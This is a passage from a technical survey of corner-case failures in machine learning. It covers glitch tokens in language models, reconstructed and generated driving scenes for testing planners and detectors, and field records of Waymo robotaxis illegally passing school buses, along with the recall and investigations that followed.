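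Schmidt and colleagues object that dealing with corner cases one by one doesn't scale. This is a good reason not to rely on experts' lists to find unknown failures. But once a failure has occurred, somebody has to describe it, and a precise description makes it much easier to test an explanation.

### An illustrative record: the green shirt

The record below is invented. It shows what an analysis of the pedestrian in front of the hedge could contain.

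- **Failure:** a segmentation model labels most of the pedestrian's shirt "vegetation".
- **Conditions:** the developers have saved the image, the camera settings and the model version. The failure recurs in ten out of ten runs.
- **Properties:** the case is natural, the image quality is good, and relevance is high because the pedestrian is close to the lane. Novelty is unknown until someone counts the people in green clothes in the training data.
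- **Proposed explanation:** the model has learned to treat large green areas as vegetation.
- **Parameters to vary:** the colours of the shirt and the background, the texture of the fabric, and the visibility of the outline.

| Variation | Prediction | Result that would count against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Open and save the image in the editing software | Still "vegetation" | "Person", which would mean that the editing itself has an effect |
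| Make the shirt red | "Person" | Still "vegetation" |
| Replace the hedge with a grey wall | Still "vegetation" | "Person", which would point to the hedge or the lack of contrast |
| Make the shirt and the hedge the same red | "Person" | Still "vegetation", which would point to the lack of contrast |
| Smooth the fabric but keep its colour | Still "vegetation" | "Person", which would point to texture |
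| Draw a dark line around the pedestrian | Still "vegetation" | "Person", which would point to the missing outline |

A red shirt is no longer green, and it also stands out from the hedge, so if the model succeeds with it, either change could be the reason. The tests with the grey wall and the red hedge separate these two explanations.

The developers should write down their predictions before they run the tests, and use more than one image. Suppose they recolour the shirts in 20 similar images. If the colour had no effect and the result on each image were equally likely to get better or worse, at least 15 results would improve only about 2 percent of the time.

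If all the predictions hold, the developers have traced the failure to the colour green, but they still have to explain how the model came to rely on it. The training data may contain too few people in green. Counting them could rule this out immediately. If the count is low, the developers could retrain one copy of the model with 500 extra images of people in green and another with 500 extra images of people in other colours. If both copies improve equally, the shortage of green clothes wasn't the cause.

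### Words that a language model can't repeat

One of the most complete analyses of this kind concerns language models, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens. It usually builds its vocabulary from a sample of text by repeatedly merging neighbouring pieces that often occur together.

*SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) described tokens that OpenAI's GPT-3 models had great difficulty repeating, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" with a space at the start. The models replaced them with other words, stopped early or gave answers that seemed evasive.

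Readers of the post found several of these strings in a list of users of r/counting, a Reddit forum where people count upwards one post at a time. Willison writes in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that one of these users, davidjl123, had made 163,477 posts there. GPT-4 read " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL".

The readers proposed that these names were common enough in the tokenizer's sample to become tokens, but that developers then removed the counting posts from the model's training data. The model therefore had tokens it had learned almost nothing about. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traced other tokens to the code of a shopping website, and *A new class of glitch tokens* reports finding the source of almost every token listed there.

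Some readers compared the evasive answers to human psychological defences, but one found a simpler explanation. He asked ChatGPT what "龍喚士" was, and it replied that he hadn't provided enough information. When he told it to repeat his question, it returned "What is?" The model was apparently answering a question with a word missing, so its request for more information was reasonable.

The same reader could not reproduce the insults and ominous answers in the original post, and asked which prompts and which model had produced them. Reproduction was also difficult because the answers could vary at temperature 0, where a model always chooses the most probable token. A commenter attributed this to low-precision arithmetic, which can change a probability by about 1 percent between calls, enough to change the answer when two tokens are almost equally probable.

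### Testing the cause

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned the proposed cause into a measurement. A model stores a list of learned numbers for each token, called its embedding. If a token never appears in training, nothing adjusts its input embedding except weight decay, a common technique that shrinks the numbers slightly at each step. Its length,

‖e‖ = √(e₁² + e₂² + …),

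should therefore be close to zero. Some models use the same embeddings for input and output, which changes how unused tokens behave. For these, Land and Bartolo measured how closely an embedding points in the same direction as the average embedding u of tokens known to be unused:

C = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖).

Tokens with a value near zero are suspicious. The most suspicious 2 percent were then tested with prompts designed to make the model very likely to repeat them. A token failed if the model always gave it a probability below 1 percent. Typically, between 0.1 and 1 percent of a model's vocabulary failed.

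The training data of the open model OLMo are public, so Land and Bartolo could compare their measurements directly with how often each token occurred in training, and they found a strong correlation. When they tested all 49,575 tokens, 191 failed, and 175 of those were among the 993 most suspicious.

A comparison between models also supports the explanation. GPT-NeoX and its tokenizer were built from the same data, and only 10 of its 993 candidates failed. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but has different training data, and more than 170 failed. The strings alone can't be the problem, since most of them work in GPT-NeoX.

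Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, tested faulty tokens by splitting the same text differently. One model described a game about building forts when asked about "fortawesome", an icon library whose name is a single token. It gave a relevant answer when the researchers split the name into several familiar tokens. Across ten models, the best available split repaired 85 percent of faulty tokens.

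That figure is higher because it comes from searching for the split that works best. Undoing only the last merge still repaired 38 to 44 percent of the failures in three models, which is strong evidence that the token, rather than the meaning of the text, causes many of them.

Tang and colleagues count a token as faulty if the model can't repeat it, spell it or count its characters. This definition covers 12 to 20 percent of each vocabulary. These tokens are not necessarily all under-trained, because a model can easily miscount the letters of a word it has seen millions of times.

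### Predicting new instances

The explanation has also led to correct predictions about models whose weights are secret. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share a tokenizer with several open models, so Land and Bartolo tested them on tokens that were under-trained in the open models, and they mishandled many of these. For Claude 2.1, Land and Bartolo looked for long tokens that occur only as part of even longer ones, and confirmed that some were faulty. None had an effect on the Claude 3 models, as the explanation predicts, because those models apparently use a different tokenizer.

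Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, used OpenAI's open model GPT-oss to look for faulty tokens in GPT-5, which has the same tokenizer. Finke found a Cyrillic string by analyzing the lengths of the open model's embeddings. When asked to repeat it, GPT-5 returned a Malayalam word for "people".

As one reader pointed out, many things besides training frequency affect an embedding's length. The first version of OLMo, for example, had no weight decay, so Land and Bartolo had to use its output embeddings instead. Length is a good way to find candidates, but the repetition test has to confirm them. *GlitchMiner* (2024) searches instead for tokens that make the model's next prediction as uncertain as possible, so it doesn't have to assume that length reflects training frequency.

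### Rebuilding a recorded drive

Repeating a drive is harder than repeating a prompt. Developers can play a recording back to a new version of the software, but as soon as the car steers differently, the recorded images no longer match what its cameras would see. Researchers therefore turn recordings into three-dimensional scenes, often with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft, coloured blobs that a computer can draw from new viewpoints.

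Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cam2Sim*, rebuilt a 450-metre residential street in Munich and checked it in three ways:

- **Geometry:** the overlap between the real and rebuilt views was 0.85 for the road but only 0.58 for cars.
- **Appearance:** a standard measure of the difference between two sets of images fell from 245.9 with CARLA's ordinary graphics to 37.7 with the rebuilt ones.
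- **Behaviour:** a simple steering network completed the street in all three real drives and all three drives with rebuilt images. With CARLA's ordinary graphics it failed every time, after less than a quarter of the route.

The ordinary simulator produced the same failure every time, but that failure didn't occur on the real street. The rebuilt version was better, but the car was outside the intended corridor at 67 percent of the measured points, compared with none in the real drives. Three successes in three attempts are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 37 percent. Because the real car never failed, the experiment couldn't show whether the rebuilt street would reproduce a real failure.

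*RECAST* (2026) points out that researchers usually judge rebuilt scenes from viewpoints close to the recorded ones, where the images are best. But testing a corner case may require the vehicle to swerve, which moves the camera away from those viewpoints. *Diffusion-guided Generalizable Enhancer for Urban Scene Reconstruction* (2026) therefore compares what detectors find in real and rebuilt images from a different camera position.

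Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, use the detector of the driving system under test. They calculate

ρ(δ) = detection score at distance δ from the recorded path / detection score on the path,

and trust the simulation only while this ratio stays at or above 0.9 and the car's heading is within 10 degrees of the recording. For the driving system UniAD, the limit was 3 metres to the side. For another system, VAD, it was 2 metres, so the same rebuilt scene can be good enough for one system and not for another.

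However, the ratio leaves out errors already present on the recorded path. UniAD's detection score was 0.380 on real images, 0.265 on rebuilt images from the recorded path, and 0.242 on rebuilt images 3 metres away. The position 3 metres away counts as trusted even though its score is 36 percent lower than on real images. AETHER reports this gap separately, and anyone investigating a missed pedestrian should check it first.

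Other road users can also create false failures. When AETHER replayed their recorded movements in 656 drives, 195 ended in a collision that wasn't the tested system's fault, nearly always because a recorded car drove into the back of the test car. When the other cars could brake, only 9 drives ended that way. Of the collisions that were the system's fault, 64 percent happened while the simulation was classed as trusted. In at least 5 percent of drives, repeating the same test changed whether a collision occurred, so a single rerun can't establish that a repair worked.

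### When only one of the two succeeds

Developers can often reproduce a failure without being able to explain it. For example, two of the cars in the night-time braking tests repeatedly failed to slow down for mannequins wearing reflective strips, and the reason is still unconfirmed. A repeatable failure is enough to test a repair, but the repair may work only for that test, for instance because the manufacturer has added mannequins with exactly those strips to its training data. Varying the clothing, as in the green-shirt record, would help to detect this.

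A failure can also be understood but hard to reproduce. The cause of the " SolidGoldMagikarp" failure is now well understood, but newer models mostly don't show it, so anyone who wants to reproduce it needs access to an old version. Random failures can be hard to reproduce too. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a million attempts, a developer who knows exactly why may still need millions of attempts to see it.

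In such cases, the best test of an explanation is whether it predicts other failures. Land and Bartolo showed that the readers were right about the usernames without using GPT-3. They used the same explanation to find faulty tokens in models that nobody had checked for them before.

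## Generation experiments: making corner cases artificially

To test whether an explanation of one failure predicts others, developers need new inputs. Land and Bartolo could type theirs. But a team that suspects its car fails to detect pedestrians who step out from behind lorries can't safely stage this with real people, and might wait years for enough recordings. Researchers therefore make such inputs artificially, both to test models and to train them.

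### Ways to make a difficult input

The method closest to the engineer's idea of a corner is to combine extreme values in a simulator, for example the lowest sun, the wettest road and the densest traffic. This varies complexity. Houben and colleagues suggest that an ontology could help a program pick promising combinations. They also describe how to find the resulting failures automatically. The simulator has the true position of every vehicle, so a program can compare it with the driving software's estimate and record any conflict. However, this method can only vary parameters that somebody has programmed into the simulator.

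*DeepXplore* (2017) did not use such parameters. It gave the same image to several similar networks and changed it step by step to make their outputs differ more. If the networks choose different classes, at least one must be wrong, so nobody has to label the image. Users could restrict the changes to realistic ones, such as different lighting. This method looks for uncertainty in the form of disagreement between models, so it misses any mistake that all the networks share, just as an ensemble does when every member confidently overlooks the same trailer.

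Metamorphic tests, such as checking that a change in contrast doesn't alter the steering angle, need only one model. The DeepTest framework, which Houben and colleagues describe, also changes geometry and sharpness. These tests mostly vary image quality. The tester has to be sure that the correct answer stays the same, which is doubtful if the change shifts a bend in the road sideways. A model also passes if it misses a pedestrian both before and after the change.

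Other methods generate whole images. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) presents PromptAttack, which uses a text-to-image model to generate images with rare combinations of traits, such as an orange van in snow seen from behind. It then measures how often a classifier fails on each combination. To limit the number of combinations, it uses combinatorial testing, a method software engineers use to test pairs of settings. PromptAttack varies how rare the combinations are, but it depends on the images matching their descriptions. If the van isn't shown from behind, the tester may attribute a failure to the wrong trait. The paper calls for more controllable and reliable image synthesis.

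Editing a real recording changes one thing and keeps the rest of the scene. An editor can therefore easily vary relevance, for example by putting the same crate on the verge or in the lane.

### Driving with only the network's output

*A-Eye* uses people's sense of danger to find relevant cases. Two people sit in a test rig, each with a steering wheel and pedals, and both can control the same car in the simulator CARLA. The "semantic driver" sees only the output of a segmentation network, plus the speed and the current traffic light. The "safety driver" sees the normal simulated view and intervenes, like a driving instructor, when the situation becomes dangerous. The software then saves the last three seconds. Because a person does the planning, an intervention usually points to a mistake in the network's perception.

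The researchers stopped training this network after five passes through the data so that it would make more mistakes. The safety driver had to intervene about once every 3.3 kilometres. The team collected 50 cases involving pedestrians, totalling 1,500 images, and used them to replace 1,500 of the 5,100 original training images.

The new images also contained more pedestrians, which might have helped on its own, so the researchers built another training set with about as many pedestrian pixels but no corner cases. They trained networks on each of the three sets for 200 passes and tested them on 21 new corner cases and 21 ordinary scenes. The scores are intersection over union for pedestrians, averaged over five runs.

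| Training set | Pedestrian pixels per scene | Score on corner cases | Score on ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,584 | 46.0 | 49.4 |
| More ordinary pedestrians | 6,101 | 54.0 | 55.9 |
| With corner cases | 6,216 | 56.8 | 53.8 |

Adding the corner cases raised the score on similar cases by 10.8 points, but adding ordinary pedestrians alone raised it by 8.0. About three quarters of the improvement could therefore have come from showing the network more pedestrians of any kind. The paper's text states that adding ordinary pedestrians had no positive effect, which contradicts these figures. On ordinary scenes, the corner cases were less useful than the ordinary pedestrians.

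The same two people then drove with the three new networks, without being told how each had been trained. The safety driver intervened 13 times in 121 kilometres with the original training set, 21 times in 163 kilometres with additional ordinary pedestrians, and 11 times in 153 kilometres with corner cases. The network trained on corner cases needed the fewest interventions per kilometre, but the numbers are small. If it were only as good as the one trained on additional ordinary pedestrians, chance would still produce a gap this large in its favour about 8 percent of the time. The whole experiment also took place in CARLA, in good weather, so it doesn't show whether simulated cases help with real pedestrians.

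### Adding hazards to real scenes

ExceptionDrive, the test collection by Luo and colleagues, starts from real images. The team took 850 scenes from the nuScenes driving dataset and defined 21 tasks, such as a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstacle or a collapsed road surface. This gave 17,850 combinations of scene and task. The team then used a vision-language model to filter out those in which the hazard would make no sense or adding it would require rebuilding much of the scene, which left 3,446.

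An image editor then inserted each hazard, with instructions to leave the road, the lighting and the other traffic unchanged. After a vision-language model reviewed the results, 3,181 edited scenes remained. People checked a random sample of 168 and accepted 163. Probably between 1 and 7 percent of all the remaining scenes are therefore visibly flawed, too few to explain the results that follow.

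Luo and colleagues sort the tasks by the response each one requires, because a planning test needs a definition of success. Each task therefore specifies where the hazard can go, which area the car must stay out of, and which responses are acceptable.

Tests of planning software often compare the planned path with the one the human driver took when the scene was recorded. This no longer works after a hazard is edited into the scene, because the recorded path may go straight through it, and a planner that followed that path would crash but still get a perfect score. No single correct path can replace the recorded one, because braking and steering around the hazard may both be acceptable.

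### Scoring a path without a reference

ExceptionDrive instead marks a four-sided hazard region on the ground and checks whether the car would enter it. For a red light or a junction, this is the area the car has to keep clear. If u is 1 when the planned path enters the region and 0 otherwise, d is the smallest distance between the car and the region, and s is the required safety distance, the three safety scores are averages over all scenes of:

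- unsafe rate: u
- clearance compliance: (1 − u) · min(d/s, 1)
- proximity response: (1 − u) · s / (|d − s| + s)

Suppose the required distance is 1 metre. A path that passes at half a metre scores 0.5 for compliance and 0.67 for proximity. At exactly 1 metre, both scores are 1. At 3 metres, compliance is still 1, but proximity falls to 0.33 because the car stayed further away than required. Luo and colleagues therefore base their safety comparisons on the unsafe rate and compliance. A fourth measure, the trajectory shift, is the average distance between the paths planned for the original and the edited scene.

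The table gives results for seven planners. The last column, calculated from the published scores, shows the average share of the required distance that a planner kept when it stayed out of the region.

| Planner | Unsafe rate (%) | Compliance (%) | Shift (m) | Clearance when outside (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 78.1 | 21.0 | 1.57 | 96 |
| Impromptu VLA | 78.9 | 19.6 | 2.20 | 93 |
| LightEMMA | 79.5 | 18.7 | 1.68 | 91 |
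| VAD | 80.3 | 13.9 | 1.68 | 70 |
| AutoVLA | 81.9 | 10.4 | 1.97 | 57 |
| OmniDrive | 83.4 | 9.5 | 1.40 | 57 |
| DrivoR | 92.1 | 4.9 | 1.25 | 62 |

All seven planners entered the hazard region in most scenes. Impromptu VLA changed its path the most but was no safer than ST-P3, so a large change in path doesn't mean that the planner interpreted the hazard correctly.

It is harder to tell how much the planners reacted to the hazards. The main paper doesn't report how often the path planned for the original scene crossed the place where the hazard was later added. If this happened in 80 percent of scenes, an unsafe rate of 78 percent would mean that the planner avoided almost none of the hazards, but if it happened in 95 percent, the planner would have avoided nearly a fifth of them. ST-P3's compliance was between 17 and 25 percent in all six families of tasks, although the tasks range from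 damaged roads to right of way. Such similar scores would make sense if many of its safe paths had missed the hazards by luck.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a written reminder helps a small vision-language model choose among five strategies, such as slowing down or yielding. The model chose an acceptable strategy in 51.9 percent of cases without the reminder and in 70.7 percent with it. The reminders draw on the benchmark's own list of risks, so they might help less with a hazard that isn't on the list. The published scores don't show how often reminders would make a car stop unnecessarily.

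### Would the planners fail on a real road?

An edited image can contain traces of the editing that a person overlooks but a network responds to. The usual check is to make a harmless edit with the same software, such as adding a litter bin to the pavement. If the planned path moves as much as it does for a hazard, the editing itself may be responsible. The main ExceptionDrive paper reports no such control, so the trajectory shifts can't be attributed entirely to the hazards.

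Other teams have taken more precautions. *SparseWAM* (2026) warns that generative editing "can fail silently", for instance by leaving part of a removed car visible. Two people checked every edit for that study and rejected 1.82 percent. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) changes a pedestrian, which should affect the plan, and the lighting, which shouldn't. It also records the direction in which the plan changes, because a lower score doesn't show whether the planner has become more or less cautious.

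*Composing Driving Worlds through Disentangled Control for Adversarial Scenario Generation* (2026) compares how planners perform on edited and unedited generated scenes. Both contain the artefacts common to all generated video, but the planners did much worse on the edited scenes, so artefacts are less likely to explain all of the failures in such tests.

ExceptionDrive also tests planners in open loop, meaning each planner produces one path and the test ends. A real car would move a short distance, receive new images and plan again, so it might brake a moment later. The planner's record of its recent movement also still comes from a car driving on a clear road. This is realistic for a child who runs out suddenly, but a real car could have slowed down earlier for a hole that was visible from far away.

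Some hazards may be unavoidable. A car doing 50 km/h covers about 4 metres in the 0.3 seconds that Kaul and colleagues allow for reacting. If an obstacle appears 12 metres ahead, the car has 8 metres left to stop and would need to brake at about 12 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres allow. The unsafe rate would be easier to interpret if it were reported with the share of hazards a perfect driver could have avoided.

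Closed-loop tests remove some of these problems, but they usually mean going back to a simulator. *Fail2Drive* (2026) pairs each unusual route with an ordinary one in the same place with the same traffic, so a difference in results suggests that the unusual element caused it. *Fail2Drive* doesn't argue that its results transfer directly to real roads.

The most direct way to check artificial scenes is to rebuild them in reality. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) recreated 53 rendered scenes inside a real vehicle, using a real phone, a baby seat and a doll. The system's results on real and rendered images agreed 89 percent of the time. This rate is encouraging, but it includes cases where the system was right both times, and developers would want to know how many of the rendered failures happened again. Similar checks for traffic hazards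 would need a closed test track.

### Does training on generated scenes help?

Many recent generators are world models for driving, which are networks that learn from recordings to produce video of traffic. Users can specify the road, the weather and the other vehicles. Researchers usually evaluate these models by training an object detector on the generated video. The detector's standard score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

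Much of the early evidence came from unequal comparisons. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* that earlier studies often trained a detector on generated data and then on real data, which doubled the amount of training. When the detector trained on real data alone for just as long, it scored 38.4, while detectors trained with data from the five earlier generators in the comparison scored 35.4 to 38.1.

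Zeng and colleagues' own method inserts three-dimensional objects into real scenes. With 420 edited samples added to 28,130 real ones, the detector scored 38.7, a gain of 0.3 points that could easily be chance. With larger images and the same doubled training, the gain was 1.4 points, from 42.2 to 43.6. They also tried pasting the objects in without generating matching shadows and reflections. In the shortest training run, this produced 4.0 of the 4.6 points gained, so most of the benefit there came from having more objects rather than from realism. In the longest run, pasting gave no benefit, while the full method still gained 1.4 points.

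Choosing what to generate also seems to matter. In *DriveDreamer-RSI*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a GPT-6 model to look at scenes where a detector did badly and add the kinds of object the detector had trouble with to similar training scenes. The detector scored 39.8 when trained on real data alone. Regenerating nearly the whole training set raised the score to 41.9 but made the detector worse at finding bicycles. Three rounds of targeted generation raised it to 46.0 with about half as many generated images, and improved detection of each of the three rarest classes.

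But Yao and colleagues chose their targets using the same 150 scenes on which they measured the final score, picking the 75 worst in each round. Although they never copied these scenes into the training data, they gave the generator detailed information about them. Testing on a separate set of scenes would show how much of the gain remains.

The experiments also show how generated data can teach a model something false. When GPT-6 had to plan all its edits in advance, the software accepted 117 of 1,248 insertions that had changed nothing in the target area. Such an image can have the label "pedestrian" where there is only empty road. Letting GPT-6 see the result of each edit and try again reduced this problem.

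Generated images can also replace recordings from a particular place. In *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026), a detector trained on real data from other areas scored 40.0 in the target area. Adding synthetic images, including some from a digital copy of that area, raised the score to 51.0, slightly above the 48.8 achieved with real local data. These results mostly concern ordinary traffic, and the team's attempt to create a rare event, in which a car overtakes and then stops, was only preliminary.

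### Results on real rare cases

Because average scores can hide corner cases, *M4World* (2026) tests one rare object directly, a truck carrying large trees. From behind, the branches cover almost the whole vehicle. Hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings contained fewer than five clips of such trucks. The researchers adapted their generator to a few of these clips and produced 500 new ones.

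A detector trained on 50,000 real clips detected 1 percent of the tree-carrying trucks in the test. Adding the 500 generated clips to the training data raised this to 69.7 percent without changing the detector's score on ordinary objects.

This is a large improvement, but the test contained only 99 labelled boxes. At ten images per second, a single ten-second clip could supply all of them. The case study doesn't state whether the test clips were separate from those used to adapt the generator. Because so few recordings exist, the detector may have learned to recognise one or two particular trucks. The paper also doesn't compare the result with repeating the few real clips many times during training, which would take almost no extra work.

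Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLongTail*, start from real videos of rare events that show only the view ahead, such as dashcam recordings, and generate the missing side views that a driving model needs. They then test a model in closed loop on 53 rare events in a simulator rebuilt from real recordings.

| Additional training data | Driving score | Collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8 |
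| 10,000 random drives | 0.716 | 11.1 |
| Random drives and rare events with generated side views | 0.748 | 0.0 |
| Random drives and rare events with real side views | 0.764 | 0.0 |

Generated side views were almost as useful as real ones, which matters because dashcams are much more common than cars with cameras on all sides. But 85 percent of the improvement with generated views came from the random drives. For this model, a developer should probably add ordinary data first.

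Adding more examples of rare events didn't always help either. When Liu and colleagues added converted videos from Waymo's dataset, the score for uncommon vehicles rose from 0.717 to 0.765, but the score for complex intersections fell from 0.747 to 0.699. The original collection had 62 examples of police officers or workers directing traffic, and the Waymo videos had none. Data labelled "complex intersection" can therefore lack the situations in which a car fails at intersections.

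### What the generator has not learned

A generator can only combine what it learned from its own training data and instructions. *M4World* found that training on general driving data didn't guarantee control over rare objects, so the generator had to be adapted separately for each one. Even for ordinary requests, an automatic judge recognised the requested type of object in only 90.6 percent of generated image sections, compared with 95.4 percent in real video.

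If a generator has the same gaps as the car's model, its output can't fill them. A generator trained on street scenes without trams won't show how trams move, however many clips it produces. Generators first trained on large collections of internet video have an advantage because they have probably learned what trams look like. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) adapts such a general model to driving and reports better detection and driving policies, especially in challenging scenarios.

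*Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that a generator steered towards dangerous scenes may produce physically implausible events, or many versions of the same few events. A planner could then perform better on the generated scenes without becoming safer on the road. The survey also notes that researchers still lack standard ways to measure how much of the long tail a generator covers.

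People also have to think of a case before they can request it. Somebody had to describe each of ExceptionDrive's 21 tasks, and *M4World* generated tree-carrying trucks because they were already a known case. Before e-scooters existed, hardly anyone would have thought to request one. Once a car has recorded the first few, a generator can produce thousands more in rain, in the dark or behind parked vans.

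## Field records: failures of systems in use

Many corner cases are discovered only when a system fails in use. The public learns about them from videos, police citations, recall filings and accident investigations. These records prove that a failure can happen, and a thorough investigation can establish how, but they rarely show how often. Calculating a rate requires knowing how many times the system encountered the situation and what share of its failures was recorded.

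### Robotaxis that passed school buses

US school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign while children get on or off. Drivers in Texas must stop and stay stopped, but Waymo's robotaxis have repeatedly failed to do so.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a stopped school bus. According to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car drove across the front of the bus near children who were getting off, turned left around it and continued past the stop arm. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, which opened an investigation in October, lists only one incident, known from a media report. But the agency thought others were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

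The school district in Austin, Texas, had already recorded many more cases. Its 20 November letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025), counts 19 in which the company's cars illegally passed school buses. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Probing Reports of Waymos Illegally Passing School Buses 19 Times* (2025) quotes the district's lawyer on one car that passed a bus while a student was still in the road.

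Austin may stand out because its school buses have cameras. The district installed them on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, expects many more violations in places where buses lack such cameras. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented incidents, which could mean that none happened or nobody recorded them.

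Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers. By mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24 by Waymo's cars. If half of a year's passes fall between August and mid-January, Waymo was responsible for about 0.7 percent of the passes in that period. Its cars did worse than the average driver only if they made up less than 0.7 percent of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. Neither Waymo nor the district seems to have published that share.

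### The cause given in the recall

Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December 2025. According to its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), one part of the software is meant to keep cars from holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. Another part predicts what other road users intend to do, and Waymo changed the prediction method in a release dated 20 August. With the new method, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

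The repair made the cars prioritize staying stopped over getting out of the way. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The company told Axios that the cars now handled these situations better than human drivers (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025), and it refused the district's request to stop driving during school travel times.

The district pointed out that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo had announced the update. Waymo installed the update in stages, so some of those cars may not have received it yet, which weakens this evidence against the repair. But the staged installation can't explain the violations in January and March 2026.

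### Seven buses in a car park

In early December the Austin school district offered to help. It provided a car park and seven buses of different makes, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session. Waymo described the session as collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions" (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). The district's transport director told School Transportation News that Waymo's cars committed another two or three violations afterwards.

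Koopman gives this episode, from a March 2026 WIRED article, as an example of retraining that failed. He suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one large network learns to drive directly from sensor data, making it hard for engineers to find the data that would change an unwanted behavior.

The episode is weak evidence for either claim. Waymo may not have trained on the new recordings before the next violations, and four hours with parked buses is a small sample of what happens on a street. The recall report also describes a fault in how two parts of the software worked together, which pictures of more light patterns wouldn't correct. Such pictures could help only if the cars also had trouble recognising the signals, as one car apparently did a month later.

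### A wrong answer from Michigan

At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, and a vehicle with an automated driving system passed it while they were boarding. The weather was clear and the road was dry. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, reconstructs the event in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

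An empty, oncoming Waymo robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its stop arms out. Three cars with human drivers then passed the bus. The robotaxi sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person in Novi, Michigan, who advises the car. Another car passed before the assistant answered "No". The robotaxi then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. Nobody was hurt.

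Koopman lists four requirements for remote assistance: the car must request help when it needs it, the assistant must understand the scene, there must be enough time and control to solve the problem, and something must limit the harm when the assistant makes a mistake. This car did request help, but the assistant gave the wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined why, and its preliminary report doesn't describe what the assistant could see.

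According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo's cars can reject a suggestion from a remote assistant. Whether this car should have done so depends on the probability it had already assigned to the signals being active. If assistants are wrong 2 percent of the time, a "No" lowers an initial probability of 50 percent to 2 percent, but it lowers 90 percent only to about 16 percent, which is far too high when children may be crossing. A car that treats the answer as final ignores its own evidence. The preliminary report doesn't give the car's estimate.

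### What the November 2026 query can establish

The violations continued. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing* reports one that occurred on 25 March 2026, while children were boarding a school bus. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the repair.

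This proves that the repair didn't end the violations, but it doesn't show whether they became more or less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the repair, and the query opened about 51 weeks after that. If the repair had changed nothing and the cars had met the same number of buses every week, 85 percent of the incidents would have come after the repair. The weekly rate fell by nearly three quarters if only 60 percent did, and more than tripled if 95 percent did. School holidays and the growth of the fleet also complicate the comparison.

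NHTSA presumably knows the actual share, but it marks the total count as confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post about the filing.

Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). That is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a citation requires someone to record the violation and the police to act on it. The first event in Waymo's recall report led to no citation, and Waymo found it by monitoring its cars.

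### Were these corner cases?

The event of 12 January was not a corner case under BSI's definition, which requires a rare combination of values. School buses are common on American roads, and the car met this one on a dry street on a clear morning. The event was a corner case under Houben and colleagues' definition, because the car behaved incorrectly. Under ISO 21448, the bus's signals would count as a triggering condition, since they led to dangerous behaviour in a car with no broken parts.

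Definitions based on training data are harder to apply because Waymo's data are not public. The recall report gives some reason to doubt that the data lacked school buses. If the fault began with the August release, earlier versions had handled the same buses without it. A shortage of examples could still have affected the new prediction method, but the report doesn't mention one.

Koopman's rule is that a mistake without an equipment defect must come from too little training. The failure in the recall report doesn't fit this rule well, because the report describes a conflict between two goals, and Waymo's remedy was to change which one takes priority. The doubtful signals on 12 January fit better, because the car sent a request for help with something it couldn't recognise reliably. Investigators who filed both failures under "school bus" would miss this difference, and might have engineers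 collect data when they needed to change the priority between goals.

### Taking the cars off the road

Shrinking the operational design domain is an alternative to collecting more data, as Waymo's other recalls show. NHTSA records a recall of 3,791 vehicles over flooded roads, with changes to Waymo's operations as an interim remedy. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (July 2026) covers cars driving at speed through freeway construction zones.

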